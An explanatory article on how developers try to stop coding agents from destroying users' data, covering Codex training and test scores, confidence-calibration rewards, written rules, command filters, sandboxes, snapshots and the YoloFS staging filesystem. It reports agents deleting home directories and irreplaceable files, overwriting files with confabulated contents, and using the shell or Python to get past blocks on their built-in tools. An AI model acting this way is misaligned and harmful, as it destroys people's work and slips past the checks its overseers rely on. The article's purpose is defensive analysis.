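OpenAI has trained its coding models to leave users' work alone, which can prevent a deletion even if the model wrongly believes it could rebuild the data. Other researchers have trained models to judge their own answers more accurately, and engineers have built tools that keep the old data, so a wrong judgement does less harm.

### Rewarding models for leaving edits alone

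OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session. To address this, it changed the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. A simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received a reward if it finished the session without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line tool that tell the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

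To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test that plants user changes in a project and checks whether the agent destroys them. According to OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the launch figures, scores rose from 66% for GPT-5-Codex to 76% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session without touching the work of a simulated user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeated both tests for the next model:

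| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% | 57% |

The jump from 76% to 88% coincided with the new training, but the added instructions may account for part of it. OpenAI says it tested and deployed models before GPT-5.6 with extra cautious prompting, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%, compared with 88% for a recent version of GPT-5.5. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 81% and 73%.

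A model can avoid destroying data and still fail at its task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the task correctly without overwriting the user's data in 44% of cases. GPT-5.5 left the data intact but got the task wrong in another 44%, and Sol did so in another 39%.

### General care or a trained habit

GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on the undo test, preserving the user's work in 8% of cases compared with 18%. This suggests that the training had not taught it to take care of other people's work in general. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI trained specifically on this kind of clean-up, preserved the user's work in 53% of cases. A reluctance to revert anything could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex almost never undid its own changes perfectly, but a reluctant model should also have preserved more of the user's work than its predecessor did.

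OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so the difference between 8% and 18% may be due to chance. Chance could easily explain it with 50 runs per model, but not with 500. The models also differ in other parts of their training. Still, the large improvement came only after OpenAI trained on the situation it was testing, which suggests that the models learned what to do in each situation more than a general habit of protecting data.

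The undo test is closer to rebuilding from memory than the avoidance test is. The agent can't restore the old version of a file from Git, because that would also discard what the user has added since. It has to know which changes were its own and what the text was before them. GPT-5.5 did this perfectly only about half the time. Some of those failures may come from losing track of who changed what rather than from forgetting the text.

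In the constructed example, the developer had tuned the configuration file long before the session began. The training for GPT-5.3-Codex rewarded the model for preserving edits that appeared while it was working. An agent with this training might take the same care with older custom lines, or it might treat the whole file as what it was asked to fix. OpenAI's scores don't show which it would do.

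### Changes after the GPT-5.6 deletions

In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' home directories, Thibault Sottiaux announced changes to Codex. He said OpenAI was guiding more users towards safer permission modes, adding safeguards to the harness, and updating the developer message, which holds standing instructions for the model (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*).

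Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by late August, Codex checked the target of any deletion command before running it, and full access could no longer be turned on by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI also told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary clean-up, and added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. Neither article gives results for that training.

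Most of these changes address the mistake behind the July deletions, in which the model deleted the wrong folder. The agent in the constructed example deletes the file it means to delete, so checking the target would not reveal a problem.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for high-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover more than deletions, so they don't show how far data loss alone has fallen. Complaints have continued about other models of the same generation. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, GitHub user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for damage that cost over $10,000, though one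 complaint can't show whether such losses have become rarer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agent might also delete less if it knew how little it remembered. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model sounds. In 2025, Mehul Damani and co-authors at MIT published *Beyond Binary Rewards*, in which the model states a confidence c with each answer and loses a Brier penalty:

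reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.95², or about 0.90, at 95% confidence and 0.09 at 30% confidence. Always reporting low confidence is penalized too, because a right answer at 30% confidence gets a penalty of 0.49.

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

For any given p, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, and that maximum rises with p. The reward therefore encourages the model both to be right and to state its confidence accurately. The model described earlier, which has a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole configuration file right, can expect a reward of about −0.67 if it states 95% confidence and about 0.02 if it states 12.5%.

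Damani and co-authors trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions that require combining several facts. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same. Calibration also improved on types of questions not used in training, though calibration errors there were often still large. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

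The Brier penalty does little to discourage slight overconfidence near certainty, which is where decisions about deletion fall. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of rebuilding a file but claims 99.9%. The false claim raises its expected penalty by only (0.999 − 0.99)², or 0.000081. Yet if the agent deletes without making a copy whenever it claims a chance above 99.8%, the false claim leads it to skip the copy.

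A logarithmic penalty is much stricter when stated confidence is near 0% or 100%. Paul Stangel and co-authors at the Technical University of Munich used one in 2025 to train models to express confidence. Claiming 99.9% instead of 99% adds about 0.014 to the agent's expected penalty, roughly 170 times what it adds under the Brier penalty. But the logarithmic penalty can backfire when a developer combines it with a reward for right answers. A model with an even chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, while one that deliberately answered wrong and stated 0% confidence would score zero. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

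Nobody has reported using such rewards to train an agent's judgement of whether it can reproduce a file. The test proposed in the previous section could supply the training examples, and its hidden tests could determine whether each rewritten file counts as correct.

Better calibration might not change what the agent does. The agent could accurately estimate its chance of rebuilding a file when a trainer asks, but never consider that chance before running `rm`. It could also destroy something it knows it can't replace, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the security certificate. Training would therefore have to reward the decision as well, for instance by letting the agent copy the file first for a small penalty.

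### Written instructions

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially cautious with potentially destructive actions, explaining that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, for example by making its choices clear and reversible so it can keep working.

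OpenAI publishes the prompts for its coding agent, Codex, with the agent's source code. In versions from late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI instructs the model never to revert changes it did not make unless the user asks, and not to run `git reset --hard` or `git checkout --` without the user's request or approval. Copies of Claude Code's prompt that users have extracted contain instructions to consider how reversible an action is and to check with the user before taking one that is hard to undo.

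Instructions of this kind help, but agents don't follow them reliably. In CAVE-BENCH, a written rule prevented about two-thirds of the damage to correct work. Zhong and colleagues quote an agent in the catalogue of 290 reports that told its user it gets focused on the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules", although an agent's own explanation is weak evidence.

Compaction can also remove instructions, and Zhong and colleagues point out that even a better model can't follow a rule it can no longer read. A harness can keep its standing instructions available by resending them with every query. A user's earlier request can still be lost unless the harness stores it separately.

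A rule about irreversible actions has another weakness against this failure, because the agent has to decide which actions are irreversible. An agent that believes it can recreate the configuration file will consider the deletion reversible, so it can follow the rule and still destroy the only copy. A safer rule would be to copy any file that has no backup before deleting or overwriting it. The agent can follow this rule even if it misjudges how well it remembers the file.

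### Blocking commands and asking for approval

A harness can enforce some rules without relying on the model to follow them. It can restrict its own file tools, filter shell commands, or run them in a sandbox. By default, a local Codex session can edit files only in the current project and asks for approval before going beyond that. OpenAI says a call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool's maker has labelled the call destructive.

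Zhong and colleagues found failures of these guards in 147 of the 290 reports. In 77, the agent used the shell to do something that the harness had blocked its built-in tools from doing. Another 52 involved filters that check a command's text rather than its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, for example, does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file. The filters in the harnesses they compared have up to about 150 default rules, but many commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can vary between projects.

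Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, in some cases because they were too strict for legitimate work such as running tests. Users who keep getting requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox may turn it off. A sandbox also leaves files in the project open to changes, including the configuration file in the constructed example.

Approval depends on a person reading and understanding the request. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested permission to run a shell script with its own error checks. After dozens of such requests, users often approve everything or switch on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run without asking. Even an attentive developer would struggle to judge a request to delete the configuration file, because the request would include the file's name but not the fact that compaction had removed most of the file's contents from the agent's context.

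### Keeping the old version

An agent's overconfidence matters less if there is a stored copy of the data, and it is safer for the system to make that copy automatically. An agent that makes its own copy has to choose more paths and often deletes temporary files afterwards, and it can get these steps wrong too. In one case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In another, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent was working on the safeguard itself.

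Many filesystems can take snapshots through copy-on-write. When a program changes a file, the filesystem writes the new data to a different place on the disk and keeps the old data for the snapshot. A snapshot therefore takes almost no space at first. An administrator can schedule one every hour, and a harness could trigger one before each shell command.

Another method is to move deleted files to a recoverable store, such as the trash folder on a desktop computer. The `rm` command bypasses the trash, so the harness would have to replace it. Even then, the agent could still delete files through Python. A trash folder also doesn't preserve the earlier contents of files that the agent overwrites.

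Zhong and colleagues designed a filesystem for agents, YoloFS, that combines several of these ideas. A session works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stages the changes, meaning it holds them separately while the user's original files stay as they were.
2. The agent can inspect what the command changed, including side effects it did not expect.
3. If something is wrong, the agent returns to an earlier snapshot and tries another approach.
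4. At the end, the user reviews the staged changes and either commits them to the real files or rejects them.

The user can also adjust which files the agent may access during the session, without writing a complete policy beforehand. Because YoloFS works inside the Linux kernel, it detects the effect of a change whether the agent used `rm`, Python or a build tool. The researchers connected YoloFS to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

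Agents using the YoloFS filesystem noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. With so few tasks, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they asked the user for input less often with it. YoloFS slowed ordinary file operations very little, even with hundreds of snapshots.

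In the other three tasks with side effects, the agent left the damage in place because the changes looked like part of the job. An agent that confabulated a file would probably see it the same way, since it believes the new version is right. The user would then have to catch the error in review. YoloFS still has the original, so the developer can compare the files and see that the timeout changed from 95 seconds to 30.

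The safeguards would have different effects in the constructed example, where the agent deletes an untracked file with `rm`:

| Safeguard | Old file survives? | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of edits made with the agent's file tools | Not reliably | Find another copy |
| Trash folder | Only if the harness redirects `rm` | Look there before someone empties it |
| Hourly snapshots | Yes, as of the last snapshot | Notice the loss before the snapshot expires |
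| Staging, as in YoloFS | Yes, until the user commits | Spot the missing settings during review |

### Where undo fails

A local filesystem can't stage changes made on another machine. If an agent tells a remote database to drop a table, the command goes over the network and changes no local files. Zhong and colleagues treat remote systems as a separate problem. Many database services can restore data to an earlier point, but this also removes everything other people have written since, so someone has to merge those changes back in. Restoring data also can't make a leaked password secret again.

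A destructive command can also remove the backups. PocketOS's founder reported that deleting the storage volume deleted its backups too, because the hosting company kept them in the same volume. Similarly, deleting a project folder deletes any Git history stored inside it. A snapshot is much safer if the agent's credentials can't delete it, which usually means a separate account has to own it.

Storage can also become expensive. Deleted data takes up space until the snapshot holding it expires, so an agent that deletes and regenerates 20 GB of build output ten times a day would use an extra 200 GB daily, or 2.8 TB over 14 days. An administrator would sensibly exclude build folders and caches from snapshots, but might also exclude an irreplaceable settings file, as can happen with Git's list of ignored files.

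Reviewing changes at the end of a session can tire people just as approving them during the session can. If the agent rewrote all 400 lines and changed their order, a comparison would mark nearly every line as changed, and the three lost settings would be hard to find. A tool that compared the settings by name would help, and so would requiring the agent to explain every value it removed.

Reliable undo might also make people and agents less careful. A developer who has rewound several bad sessions without trouble may stop reading the agent's changes. An agent that learns in training that deleted files always come back may delete just as freely on a server without snapshots. Nobody has reported measuring either effect with coding agents.

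If undo makes agents more careless, they would have to become much more careless to cancel out its benefit, as long as users notice the damage. For example, if undo recovers 90% of wrongly deleted files, agents would have to delete ten times as many before the total loss returned to its old level. Damage is harder to notice when the agent has replaced the original with made-up data. If developers discover only half of these replacements in time to restore the original, the loss would return to its old level once agents made twice as many.
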